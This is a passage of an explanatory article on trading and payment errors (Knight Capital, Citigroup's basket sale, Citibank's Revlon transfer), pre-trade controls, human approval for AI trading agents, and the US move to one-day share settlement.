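| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server sends child orders without stopping, and senior staff see a large position building up. |
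| Between 9:30 and about 10:15 | Staff remove the new code from the seven servers where it works. Power Peg starts on those servers too. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders. |

The SEC's order does not give the exact time of the attempted repair, so readers cannot use it to calculate how much of the loss the repair caused. Staff were looking for the fault while the router was still connected to the market.

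The 212 customer orders that set off Power Peg at Knight produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and now had to deliver them.

Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions. Spread over 45 minutes, that averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, although Knight realised the loss only as it got rid of the shares.

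Knight could not have reviewed the trades individually, because there were about 1,480 a second. Its staff did have other chances to prevent or limit the loss. They had almost an hour and a half to act on the emails before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC also found that a second technician could have discovered the missing code with a simple double-check. This would have applied the maker-checker rule to software, and Knight had several days to do it.

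Even after 9:30, a person had time to disconnect the router. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account Knight used for several purposes, so staff could not quickly see where they came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

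The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on an exchange.

### Which trades an exchange will cancel

American exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, but usually only if its price was far from a reference price, normally the last price before the disruption. In 2012, the required difference for a mistake in a single stock was 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for shares above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for shares above $50. If an event affected 20 or more stocks, the required difference was 30%.

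Knight's error affected 154 stocks, so exchanges could cancel only trades priced at least 30% too high or too low. If Knight's router had bought a $20 share for $23, the price would have been 15% too high. An exchange could have cancelled that trade if the error had involved only that stock, but with 154 stocks affected, Knight would have had to keep the share. At $27, or 35% too high, the trade would have qualified for cancellation. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

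Most prices had not moved nearly that far. The SEC counted 75 stocks in which Knight made up more than a fifth of the trading and helped move the price by more than 5%. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10%. Knight lost so much because it made a huge number of trades at moderately bad prices.

A firm gets less relief when its mistake affects more stocks, because an exchange cannot easily tell a mistake from a real change in the market when many stocks move together. The exchanges had adopted fixed thresholds after the "flash crash" of May 2010. They had chosen that day's cut-off of 60% after the event, so traders could not know in advance which trades would stand.

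Cancelling a trade can also hurt the firm on the other side. A fund that sold shares to Knight at a good price may have reinvested the money within seconds. If the exchange cancelled the sale, the fund would own both investments and might have to sell one at a loss. Some investors got worse prices on 1 August because of Knight's orders, and most of their trades were not cancelled either.

### Citigroup's basket sale

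On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion instead, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

The order system let a trader enter the size of a basket in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for units. Another field should have multiplied the units by the index price, $7,684.40, which would have revealed the mistake. But its data feed was down, so the system multiplied by −1 instead. The trader saw −58,000,000, as expected for the intended sale, and continued. Other fields on the screen showed the order's correct total value.

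At 08:56 the system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. Reading them all would have taken about 40 screens, but the trader could dismiss them without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them together. One of the soft blocks was supposed to show the value of the whole basket, but showed only a message that the value could not be found because market data were missing.

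A last confirmation window did show the remaining value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after execution had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
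| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The hard blocks that worked applied to each stock separately, rejecting any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Citigroup had no hard block in London on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion, and the same limit in London would have stopped the entire basket.

The remaining orders went to a VWAP algorithm, which planned to sell over the rest of the day. Citigroup used it to get a better price, but the slow pace also gave the trader time to cancel. Other controls suspended orders, for example when the system sent them too fast. One suspended orders in a stock when its price moved 15%. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% at the start of the Covid pandemic, when markets were more volatile, and had not reviewed it since. A 5% limit would have suspended more orders.

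The team that normally watched the algorithms was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Instead, its staff called other desks and checked newswires to find out why European shares were falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the incident at 09:31.

By then the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded a client's trade. The system should have shown a position of about $1.075 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if shares fell, and that position was growing quickly. This informal reconciliation worked because the risk system did not rely on the faulty field in the order screen. The trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, after several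 attempts.

Citigroup had sold only about 0.3% of what the trader entered, but that was still 24 times what the trader intended to sell. The MSCI Europe ex UK index, which tracks European shares outside the UK, briefly fell to just over 4% below its previous close.

| | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first wrong trades to stop | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Unwanted positions or sales | $6.65bn | $1.4bn |
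| Loss | Over $460m | $48m |
| Average loss per minute | $10.2m | $3.5m |

The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The FCA (2024) told other firms to make sure their controls suit "the speed and complexity of financial markets".

### Limits before an order leaves the firm

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and was already in force when Knight failed. It requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to keep customers and the firm itself within preset credit or capital limits. The broker must also try to block orders that have an implausible price or size or that look like duplicates. It must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

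A limit on the size of each order can miss errors that a limit on the total would catch. Knight's executions averaged about 100 shares, so a limit on each order would have let nearly all of them through. Either a limit on the firm's total position or a comparison of the orders entering and leaving SMARS could have stopped the router almost at once. At Citigroup, the $2 billion limit on each stock order caught more than half the basket by value, while a limit on the total would have caught all of it.

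A hard block has to be set above the largest trade the desk might legitimately make, which leaves room for serious mistakes. After the incident, Citigroup set its London basket limit at $4 billion. If a trader meant to sell $58 million and entered $3.9 billion, 67 times the intended amount, the order would still fall under that limit, though other limits might stop it. A limit also doesn't stop a trader from selling the wrong company or buying instead of selling, as long as the amount is ordinary.

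Soft blocks can have lower thresholds because a person decides whether to go ahead, but lower thresholds cause more false alarms. A trader who sees a long list of warnings on legitimate trades will learn to click through them, and may miss a serious warning in the same list.

People can also loosen limits that get in their way. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a maximum-value setting 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required.

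### Trading halts and kill switches

A trading halt applies to everyone, whatever caused the price to move. American exchanges now keep each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The whole market normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close.

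The bands were introduced in 2013, the year after Knight's orders. In 2012, trading in a large company's shares paused if the price moved 10% within five minutes, but this protection applied only from 9:45 a.m., 15 minutes after Knight's orders started. The present bands would probably have interrupted some of Knight's trading, but they would do little about a mistake that moves many shares by 2% or 3% each. A 4% fall in an index, such as the one in Europe in 2022, would not stop the whole American market.

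A trading halt gives people time to find out what happened, but it does not reverse trades already made. It also prevents other investors from selling when they may urgently need cash.

A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. An exchange, a broker or an automatic rule may trigger it. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists controls that halt a malfunctioning system among the lessons of the SEC's order against Knight. Knight would have lost about $51 million if it had cut off its router after five minutes and the loss had grown at a steady rate.

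Someone has to be willing to use the switch that disconnects a broker. If the broker handles a tenth of the market, disconnecting it strands its customers' orders, and the broker could lose a day's business to a false alarm. Staff who are unsure whether the firm is at fault may wait for more information, as Citigroup's desk did when it consulted the newswires.

| Control | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
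| Limit on each order | One order of absurd size or price | Thousands of small wrong orders |
| Limit on the total position | Small errors that add up | A wrong trade of ordinary size |
| Trading halt | Large, sudden price moves from any source | Errors spread thinly over many shares |
| Kill switch | Any error that somebody or some program recognises | Trades already executed |

### Human sign-off for AI agents

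An AI agent can work towards a goal through a series of steps, such as comparing prices and placing an order, without a person directing each one. Financial firms use such agents widely but seldom let them trade.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected their current or planned agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings come from only 105 firms and do not represent the whole sector.

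A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, gives a very different impression. It found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The two surveys may define autonomy differently, since an agent that answers customers' emails unaided has some autonomy even if it can't place large stock orders.

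JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, the Financial Times reported in November 2026, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026)). Lichtenberg writes that nearly all big banks require a person to approve autonomous transactions above certain thresholds, but he gives no figures for individual banks. He cites a $1 million threshold from a set of industry "Guardrail Protocols" from early 2026, but does not say who wrote them.

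Requiring approval for each transaction above $1 million would not have helped Knight. Its executions averaged about 100 shares, so a share would have had to cost $10,000 for a typical trade to reach that threshold. Blankfein's 70,000 transactions could add up to almost $70 billion if each were just under $1 million. A bank could instead require approval each time an agent's running total grows by a fixed amount. With an interval of $100 million, Knight's router would have needed approval about every 40 seconds, which a person could manage. The first request would have come within the first minute, and nobody at Knight could have explained the purchase.

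Whether approval catches an error still depends on what the person looks at. Citigroup's trader entered the order and then approved $196 billion with the figure on the screen. Under the maker-checker rule, a colleague would have had to approve the order.

Some firms doubt that human approval can remain the main protection. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports on meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that AI agents made it harder to keep a "human-in-the-loop", and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have suggested that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop. That is reasonable for child orders,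 which nobody can approve, but less convincing for parent orders, because a trader can take a minute to review a sale of several billion dollars of shares before it begins.

The FCA still expects human oversight. In October 2026 it told firms to set triggers for referring problems to staff and to make senior managers personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

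A firm's staff cannot see what trading agents at other firms are doing, and its own limits don't take those agents into account. If agents at ten firms sell on the same news, each order may be sensible and within its limit, but together the orders may cause a sharp fall in prices. In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that such interaction could amplify volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank had already confirmed plans to test whether trading agents herd together, as Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reported in April.

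Firms must also report significant AI failures and near-misses to the FCA. Smaller incidents preceded the large ones at both Citigroup and Knight. Citigroup lost $2.7 million in May 2018 when an exchange rejected both halves of a paired trade and staff resubmitted only part of the purchase in time. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

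## Share settlement cut from five days to one

A stock trade is binding once it executes, but the shares and the money change hands later. In the meantime, the firms involved check that their records of the trade agree. American firms had five business days for this until 1995, and have had one since 28 May 2024. They still do the main checks, now on the evening of the trade, and late deliveries are about as common as before. Failure rates do not, however, count deliveries that arrive on time but are wrong.

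### From the trade to the delivery

Suppose a pension manager buys 50,000 shares for three funds in a single order. After the trade, the manager sends the broker an allocation, which puts 30,000 shares in the first fund, 15,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. The broker sends a confirmation for each fund with the price, the number of shares and the account. The manager, or a bank acting for the fund, checks the confirmation against its own records and agrees to it, which is called affirmation. A matching service then passes the trade on for settlement.

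Two subsidiaries of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which the securities industry owns, do most of the remaining work. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), a central counterparty, guarantees trades and nets them, so a broker that sells 10,000 shares of a company during the day and buys 9,000 has to deliver only 1,000. According to DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026), the netting rate was 98.65% in April 2026, which left less than 2% of obligations to be delivered. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) holds the shares and delivers them by changing the entries in its books. Trades that settle through an investor's custodian, the bank that looks after its shares, usually bypass netting and go through DTC one by one.

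| Step | Errors it can find | Errors that tend to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Amounts that do not add up to the total bought | Two funds' shares swapped |
| Confirmation and affirmation | Wrong price, quantity, company or account | A mistake in the manager's original order |
| Comparison and netting | A trade that only one firm has recorded | A wrong trade on which both firms agree |
| Delivery | Missing shares, lack of credit | A well-formed delivery to the wrong investor |

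Affirmation is reconciliation before settlement, so the manager can still easily object if the broker has typed $44 instead of $40. But an order for the wrong company will pass every check in the table.

### When slow settlement caused the errors

American markets settled trades in one day in the 1920s. The settlement period eventually lengthened to five days as the number of investors and trades grew, according to the SEC (2022). The extra time did not prevent the paperwork crisis of the late 1960s, the worst breakdown in the history of American settlement.

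*Certificates and Computers* (Wells, 2000) explains that a seller then had to hand over a signed paper certificate, and the company's transfer agent had to issue a new one to the buyer. Few certificates covered more than 100 shares, so someone who bought 500 shares usually received five certificates. A single trade could take as many as 68 steps, with a chance of error at each. Brokers also kept one set of books for cash and another for securities, and the two had to match at the end of every day.

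A 1965 study for the New York Stock Exchange forecast that trading would double to ten million shares a day by 1975. Trading reached that level in 1967 and passed twelve million in 1968. Clerks worked ten- and twelve-hour days, and half of them left within a year. They lost certificates and entered trades wrongly or not at all, and other clerks had to spend time correcting the mistakes. One firm's errors also created work for the firms it traded with, which might have no matching record of a trade. Brokers called such a trade a "DK", for "don't know".

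A "fail" occurred when a seller missed the delivery deadline. The exchange's members had $2.67 billion of fails outstanding in April 1968 and $4.12 billion in December. That May, Lehman Brothers had $473 million of securities whose owners it could not identify, and owed its clients $219 million of securities that it could not find. It resolved all but $7 million of these differences by the end of the year.

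The industry first tried giving clerks more time. In February 1968 it extended the delivery deadline from four days to five, according to Time's *Wall Street* (1968). The exchanges closed early for several weeks, and from June they closed every Wednesday for the rest of the year. DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation* quotes a complaint that the restrictions only pushed trading into the remaining days and hours. Exchange executives also worried that clerks were treating Wednesday as a holiday. Fails more than 30 days old fell from $837 million in July to $620 million in December. But the exchange had also begun forcing firms with very old fails to buy the missing shares elsewhere, so the extra day may not have been the reason.

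By one estimate, thieves took $100 million to $400 million from investors between 1964 and 1969, and the paperwork crisis hid some of the thefts, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*.

Computers made matters worse at some firms. Brokers often stopped keeping manual records as soon as a new system started, so they had no second set to compare it with if it failed. A few also dismissed their senior clerks. Wells describes how McDonnell & Co. spent $3 million on a system that did not work, and by late 1968 the firm had 4,500 errors in its customers' accounts. Errors and bad debts cost the exchange's members $107 million in 1969, up from $13 million in 1965. By the end of 1970, nearly a sixth of American brokerage firms had gone out of business, though falling share prices and commissions also contributed.

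The lasting solution was to stop moving the certificates. The exchange's Central Certificate Service, the forerunner of DTC, opened in February 1969 to hold members' shares in one place and transfer them by bookkeeping entry. Faults kept the service from taking new deposits for several months that year. By 1971 its managers estimated that brokers were handling 75% fewer certificates because of it. A clearing house for trades made away from the exchanges followed in 1972.

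### Shorter deadlines after 1992

In 1992 a task force under the brokerage executive John Bachmann told the SEC that "time equals risk" and recommended settlement in three days. It also argued that with a shorter deadline, firms would find problems sooner, before they spread to other firms. That was reasonable given what happened in 1968, when firms left differences in their books for months. But a shorter deadline also gives firms less time to fix a problem before settlement.

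| From | Standard time between trade and settlement |
|---|---|
| 1920s | 1 business day |
| February 1968 | 5 days, up from 4 |
| June 1995 | 3 days |
| September 2017 | 2 days |
| 28 May 2024 | 1 day |

The industry drew up a plan for one-day settlement in the late 1990s. It expected to spend $8 billion and save $2.7 billion a year, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it put the plan aside to make its systems more resilient. A 2012 study for DTCC found that two-day settlement would be much cheaper and quicker to achieve. It ruled out same-day settlement, partly because firms would struggle to reconcile trades and deal with exceptions, which are trades whose records do not match.

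### Five hours instead of nineteen and a half

Under two-day settlement, firms had until 11:30 a.m. on the day after a trade to affirm it. The cutoff is now 9 p.m. on the day of the trade. For a trade at the 4 p.m. close, the time to affirm fell from 19.5 hours to 5, a cut of 74%. For a trade at 10 a.m., it fell from 25.5 hours to 11.

How much working time a firm loses depends on its staff's hours. A New York office working from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. would have had two hours after the market close and another three and a half the next morning. Now it has only the two hours after the close, unless it pays people to stay until 9 p.m. A manager in London is worse off, because the cutoff falls at 2 a.m. there for most of the year.

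In January 2024, DTCC (2024) advised firms to finish allocations by 7 p.m., which would leave two hours for confirmation and affirmation before the new 9 p.m. cutoff. It wanted firms to affirm at least 90% of trades by then, because they were already affirming about 90% by the old cutoff. In December 2023, they had affirmed 69% by 9 p.m.

| Date | Share of trades affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date |
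|---|---|
| December 2023 | 69% |
| January 2024 | 73% |
| May 2024, before the change | 88.39% |
| 29 May 2024 | 94.55% |
| April 2026 | 94.80% |

Firms now affirm more trades in 5 hours than they used to in 19.5. For most trades, most of the longer interval must have been waiting time. Both sides have the details of a trade soon after the close, and software that compares them at 5 p.m. will find the same mismatches as it would the next morning. The software can still compare every field in the shorter time, whereas a patent examiner with fewer hours searches less.

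The law also kept firms from dropping the check. The SEC's (2023) rule for one-day settlement requires brokers to have agreements or procedures for completing allocation, confirmation and affirmation by the end of the trade date. Investment advisers must keep records of these steps. Matching services must have policies to promote straight-through processing and must report on their progress each year. Reconciliation therefore still comes before settlement, unlike in the invented office of the worked example.

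DTCC breaks down the April 2026 figures by who affirms the trade. Prime brokers are firms that lend to hedge funds and process their trades.

| Who affirms | Share of eligible volume | Affirmed by 9 p.m. | Affirmed by midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime broker | 60% | 98% | 99% |
| Software, automatically after a match | 11% | 97% | 97% |
| Custodian only | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| Custodian or investment manager | 19% | 87% | 89% |

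The last two groups handle 29% of the volume but account for about three-quarters of the trades that miss the cutoff. They have improved greatly since January 2024, when custodians and managers who affirmed trades themselves met the deadline for only 51% of them, according to DTCC (2024). If a trade misses the cutoff, the parties can still arrange the delivery, but with more manual work.

People still have to resolve trades that do not match. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 trades a day, 5% of them do not match, and each mismatch takes 15 minutes of phone calls and emails, for a total of 12.5 hours of work. Three people could finish in the five and a half office hours before the old cutoff. If the mismatches appear at 7 p.m. and the firm has to resolve them by 9 p.m., it needs seven people. If better software reduces the mismatches to 1% of trades, two people are enough. A firm that shortens the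 deadline without reducing the mismatches has to hire more people or correct them more hastily.

Automated matching can also miss an error that appears in both sides' records. Many firms take their account details from ALERT, a DTCC database that supplies them for 91% of managers' allocations on DTCC's matching platform in the Americas. This prevents typing errors, but if an entry in ALERT is wrong and both sides rely on it, their records can match and the shares can still go to the wrong place.

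### Late deliveries before and after

DTCC publishes two failure rates. The NSCC rate covers deliveries that remain after trades are netted in the Continuous Net Settlement system. The DTC rate covers deliveries outside that system, including most trades through custodian banks. For both rates, a delivery fails if the seller does not provide the shares on the settlement date.

| Period | NSCC, netted trades | DTC, other trades |
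|---|---|---|
| May 2024, as reported that month | 2.01% | 3.24% |
| May 2024, as reported in 2026 | 2.00% | 2.83% |
| 29 May 2024 | 1.90% | 2.92% |
| July 2024 | 2.12% | 3.31% |
| April 2026 | 2.14% | 3.01% |

The NSCC rate was 0.14 percentage points higher in April 2026 than in May 2024. The DTC rate fell by 0.23 points if the May 2024 figure of 3.24% is right, but rose by 0.18 points if the figure of 2.83% is right. DTCC does not explain why the two figures differ, though the cause may be a later correction or a different way of averaging. The changes are small either way, and comparing single months cannot separate the effect of the deadline from ordinary variation.

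Before the change, the bond-trading platform MarketAxess warned the SEC to expect a significant number of settlement fails in cross-border trades. A dealer might buy a bond abroad for delivery in two days and have to deliver it in the United States in one. The SEC replied that dealers could borrow the bond, agree on a later date or decline the trade. DTCC's figures show no sign of a general increase in fails, but they cover shares, so they do not test the warning about bonds.

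A failure rate is also a poor measure of errors. A seller may fail to deliver because it is waiting for shares from someone else, even though every record of the trade is correct. But if the pension manager swaps two funds' allocations, the shares arrive on time and the trade counts as a success. If someone notices weeks later that the wrong fund made a profit, the manager has to move the shares and compensate the fund that lost out, but the failure rate doesn't include the mistake. The order that Citigroup's trader entered by mistake could also have settled without any fails.

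The affirmation rate has a similar weakness, because it measures how promptly firms agree on trade details, not whether those details are right. A clerk who stopped reading confirmations and accepted them all immediately would raise the rate. Firms could learn more by comparing how many trades per million they corrected after settlement before and after May 2024.

Neither rate includes the cost of meeting the deadline. Foreign investors often have to buy dollars to pay for American shares. But currency trades usually settle in two days, and New York's currency desks close about an hour after the stock market. Baillie Gifford, a Scottish investment firm, told the SEC that managers abroad would have to open currency desks in North America or Asia or add staff at home. It suggested closing the stock market an hour early, at 3 p.m., much as the exchanges had done in 1968. The SEC refused because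 it thought firms could adapt, for example by buying dollars in advance. A firm that adapts may never miss a delivery, but it has to tie up money or pay someone to work at night.

### Less time for a firm to fail

The main reason to shorten settlement was the risk of default. Suppose a broker agrees to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each and then fails. NSCC still has to pay the seller $500,000. If it can resell the shares for only $46 each, it loses $40,000. To cover such losses, it keeps a clearing fund made up of deposits from its members.

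With two-day settlement, about two days' worth of trades are unsettled at any moment. Moving to one-day settlement cuts this to one day's worth, so the amount at risk halves if trading volume stays the same. Prices also have less time to move before settlement.

On 29 May 2024 the clearing fund stood at $9.1 billion, 29% below its average for the previous quarter. In September, DTCC (2024) and two trade associations reported that the fund had averaged $9.8 billion since the change, down 23% from $12.8 billion. One likely reason the fund did not halve is that deposits must also cover losses while NSCC sells off a failed member's shares, which takes as long as it did before. Market volatility also affects the deposits, so faster settlement may not account for all of the $3 billion fall.

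Brokers can use the money for something else and are less exposed to sudden demands for cash. NSCC asks its members for more money when markets become volatile, which is when members find it hardest to raise. The SEC had in mind the first weeks of the Covid pandemic in March 2020 and the surge in "meme" stocks in January 2021.

### Why the SEC stopped at one day

Many private investors wrote to the SEC in favour of same-day or even instant settlement. The SEC agreed that settling in less than one day could eventually bring considerable further benefits. But it noted that the investors had not explained how to overcome the many obstacles that brokers, exchanges and DTCC had listed.

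Netting was one of the most important obstacles to same-day settlement. NSCC can calculate what each firm owes for the day only when it has all the day's trades. Exchanges close at 4 p.m., and when the SEC made its proposal in 2022, the Federal Reserve's payment systems completed final settlement by 6:30 p.m. That left two and a half hours to compare trades, net them and find the money. Settling each trade instantly would eliminate netting. Without netting at a rate of 98.65%, firms would have to deliver about 74 times as much.

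Mutual funds posed another timing problem for same-day settlement. They calculate their share price from closing market prices, usually between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., so many firms cannot work out what they owe until after 8 p.m., an hour and a half too late for the payment systems. Same-day settlement would also eliminate the night before settlement, which DTC uses to test different processing orders and find the one that settles the most trades.

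Having less time for corrections was also a concern. The trading firm Virtu Financial told the SEC that investment advisers would find it very difficult to allocate trades in real time, and that prime brokers would have to overhaul their systems for handling allocations and disaffirmations (when a prime broker withdraws its agreement to a trade). If the shares have already moved when a prime broker withdraws, someone has to arrange their return.

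The SEC's new rule still allows extra time for some share offerings in which banks buy the new shares from the company and resell them to investors. When a company priced such an offering after 4:30 p.m., the parties used to have four days to settle. The SEC first proposed to cut this to one, but SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, objected that unforeseen problems often arise after pricing, such as a missing signature guarantee or a delay in local court approval. The SEC accepted this and allowed two days. The argument was much stronger here than for ordinary trades because matching software does little to shorten court delays.

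Faster settlement also leaves less time to stop a fraud. The SEC counts getting sale proceeds a day sooner as a benefit to investors, but a thief who breaks into an investor's account and sells the shares also gets the money sooner. If the investor notices the sale the next morning, the broker has a day to freeze the account before the money arrives under two-day settlement, but no time under same-day settlement. Brokers can reduce this risk without slowing everyone else's trades, for example by delaying withdrawals for a few days after a customer changes the bank account on file.

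The SEC could not estimate what same-day settlement would cost or how long it would take to introduce, because the industry had not yet found solutions to the main problems. Even after the change to one-day settlement went well, DTCC and the trade associations opposed making same-day settlement the standard, saying it could introduce significant risks. These groups have a reason to stress the difficulties, because their members would have to pay for the new systems. Still, the success of the 9 p.m. cutoff does not show that firms could meet a much earlier one. In April 2026, about 5% of trades missed the 9 p.m. cutoff, even though firms had five hours after the market closed to meet it.

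### Europe and trading through the night

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland plan to move from two-day to one-day settlement on 11 October 2027. DTCC, which sells the matching services that firms would use, expects more automation there to reduce failed settlements and the cost of handling exceptions.

DTCC reports that in April 2026, firms in Europe, the Middle East and Africa agreed 97.27% of trades on its matching platform the same day, compared with 98.39% in the Americas. DTCC concludes that its clients are ready for one-day settlement. However, these firms have already automated their matching, and firms that have not are the most likely to miss a deadline.

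Europe has many national depositories, whereas nearly all American shares settle at DTC. The two sides of a European trade can agree on the price and quantity but name different depositories, and the delivery then fails. An American broker would seldom have to check the depository, so Europe may not do as well as the American results suggest.

US exchanges are preparing to trade around the clock five days a week, which makes it less obvious when the trade date ends. Lofchie reports in *DTCC Trading Platform to Accept Future-Dated T+1 Confirmations* that DTCC set 28 June 2026 as the date it would start accepting confirmations dated the following day. The affirmation cutoff stays at 9 p.m., and firms can submit these confirmations from about 9:20 p.m., except on Fridays and the day before a holiday.

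The time for checking will therefore depend on the hour of the trade. If a manager buys shares at 9:30 p.m. on Monday and the trade is dated Tuesday, the firms have 23.5 hours to affirm it, until 9 p.m. on Tuesday. If she buys them at 7:30 p.m. on Monday and the trade is dated Monday, the firms have 1.5 hours.

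## Bank payments: mistaken transfers and instant settlement

American brokers have an evening to compare their records of a share trade before the shares change hands. Someone who sends an instant bank transfer has a few seconds, and once the money arrives, she can get it back only if the recipient agrees, a bank refunds her or a court orders its return. Payments can also go wrong when people have plenty of time to check them. In 2020, three people had about an hour to review a Citibank transfer of about $900 million, and they approved it even though none of them meant to send that amount.

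### How long a payer can change her mind

Cheques gave payers the longest time to cancel a payment. A cheque might spend days in the post, and the payer could tell her bank to stop it at any point before the bank paid. Under the old UK timetable, someone who paid in a cheque on a Monday could not be sure of keeping the money until the end of Tuesday the following week, six working days later. British banks now exchange images of cheques instead of paper, and the recipient can be sure of the money by the end of the next working day.

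With batch transfers, banks collect payment orders and send them together at set times. Bacs, the British system that pays most salaries, takes three working days. The employer submits a file on the first day, the banks process it on the second, and employees receive the money on the third. A payroll clerk who realises on the first evening that she has paid someone twice can still ask her bank to remove the payment from the batch.

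| Method | When the recipient has the money | What the payer can do first |
|---|---|---|
| Paper cheque (old UK timetable) | For certain, six working days after paying it in | Tell her bank to stop it |
| Cheque image | End of the next working day | The same, with less time |
| Bacs batch transfer | Third working day | Ask her bank to withdraw it |
| Large same-day wire | Often within minutes of release | Very little after release |
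| Instant transfer | Within seconds | Nothing after she authorises it |

If a payer types the wrong account number, her bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money. UK banks aim to start this process within two working days and to return the money within 20 if the recipient does not object. That is fast enough when the money has gone to an honest stranger, but a fraudster will usually have moved it by then.

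### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

The cosmetics company Revlon took out a seven-year loan of $1.8 billion in 2016. Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 Revlon was moving some lenders into a newer loan and owed them interest up to that day. For convenience, it decided to pay interest to all the lenders at the same time. The interest came to $7.8 million, according to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025).

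*Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management*, a 2022 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, explains why such a small payment put the whole loan at risk. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to make the payment in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the loan as if Revlon were repaying all of it. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank. Because most Flexcube payments went to outsiders, the software sent money out by default unless staff overrode that setting.

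According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 trial judgment, Flexcube had boxes labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", and its instructions were to enter the wash account in all three. The employee who entered the transaction filled in only the "principal" box, whose label suggests that it is the right place to redirect the principal.

Citibank required three people to approve a payment like this, one more than the usual maker-checker rule requires. A contractor in India entered it, his team manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The second and third reviewers could see what the contractor had done, but they shared his mistaken belief that the software required only the one box. A fourth reviewer from the same team might well have approved it too.

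Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. Since $7.8 million of interest was supposed to leave, the same warning would have been accurate for a correct transaction, so it gave the reviewers no reason to stop.

They had enough time to catch the error. Citibank received Revlon's money at 4:54 p.m., and the wires went out at about 6 p.m. If the approval screen had shown the total leaving the bank beside the $7.8 million received from Revlon, any of the three could have spotted the problem in seconds.

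The next day Citibank reviewed its accounts, found that the principal had gone and asked for it back, but the wires were already final. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The managers acting for the other lenders refused and kept $504 million, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*.

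### Two courts on the same facts

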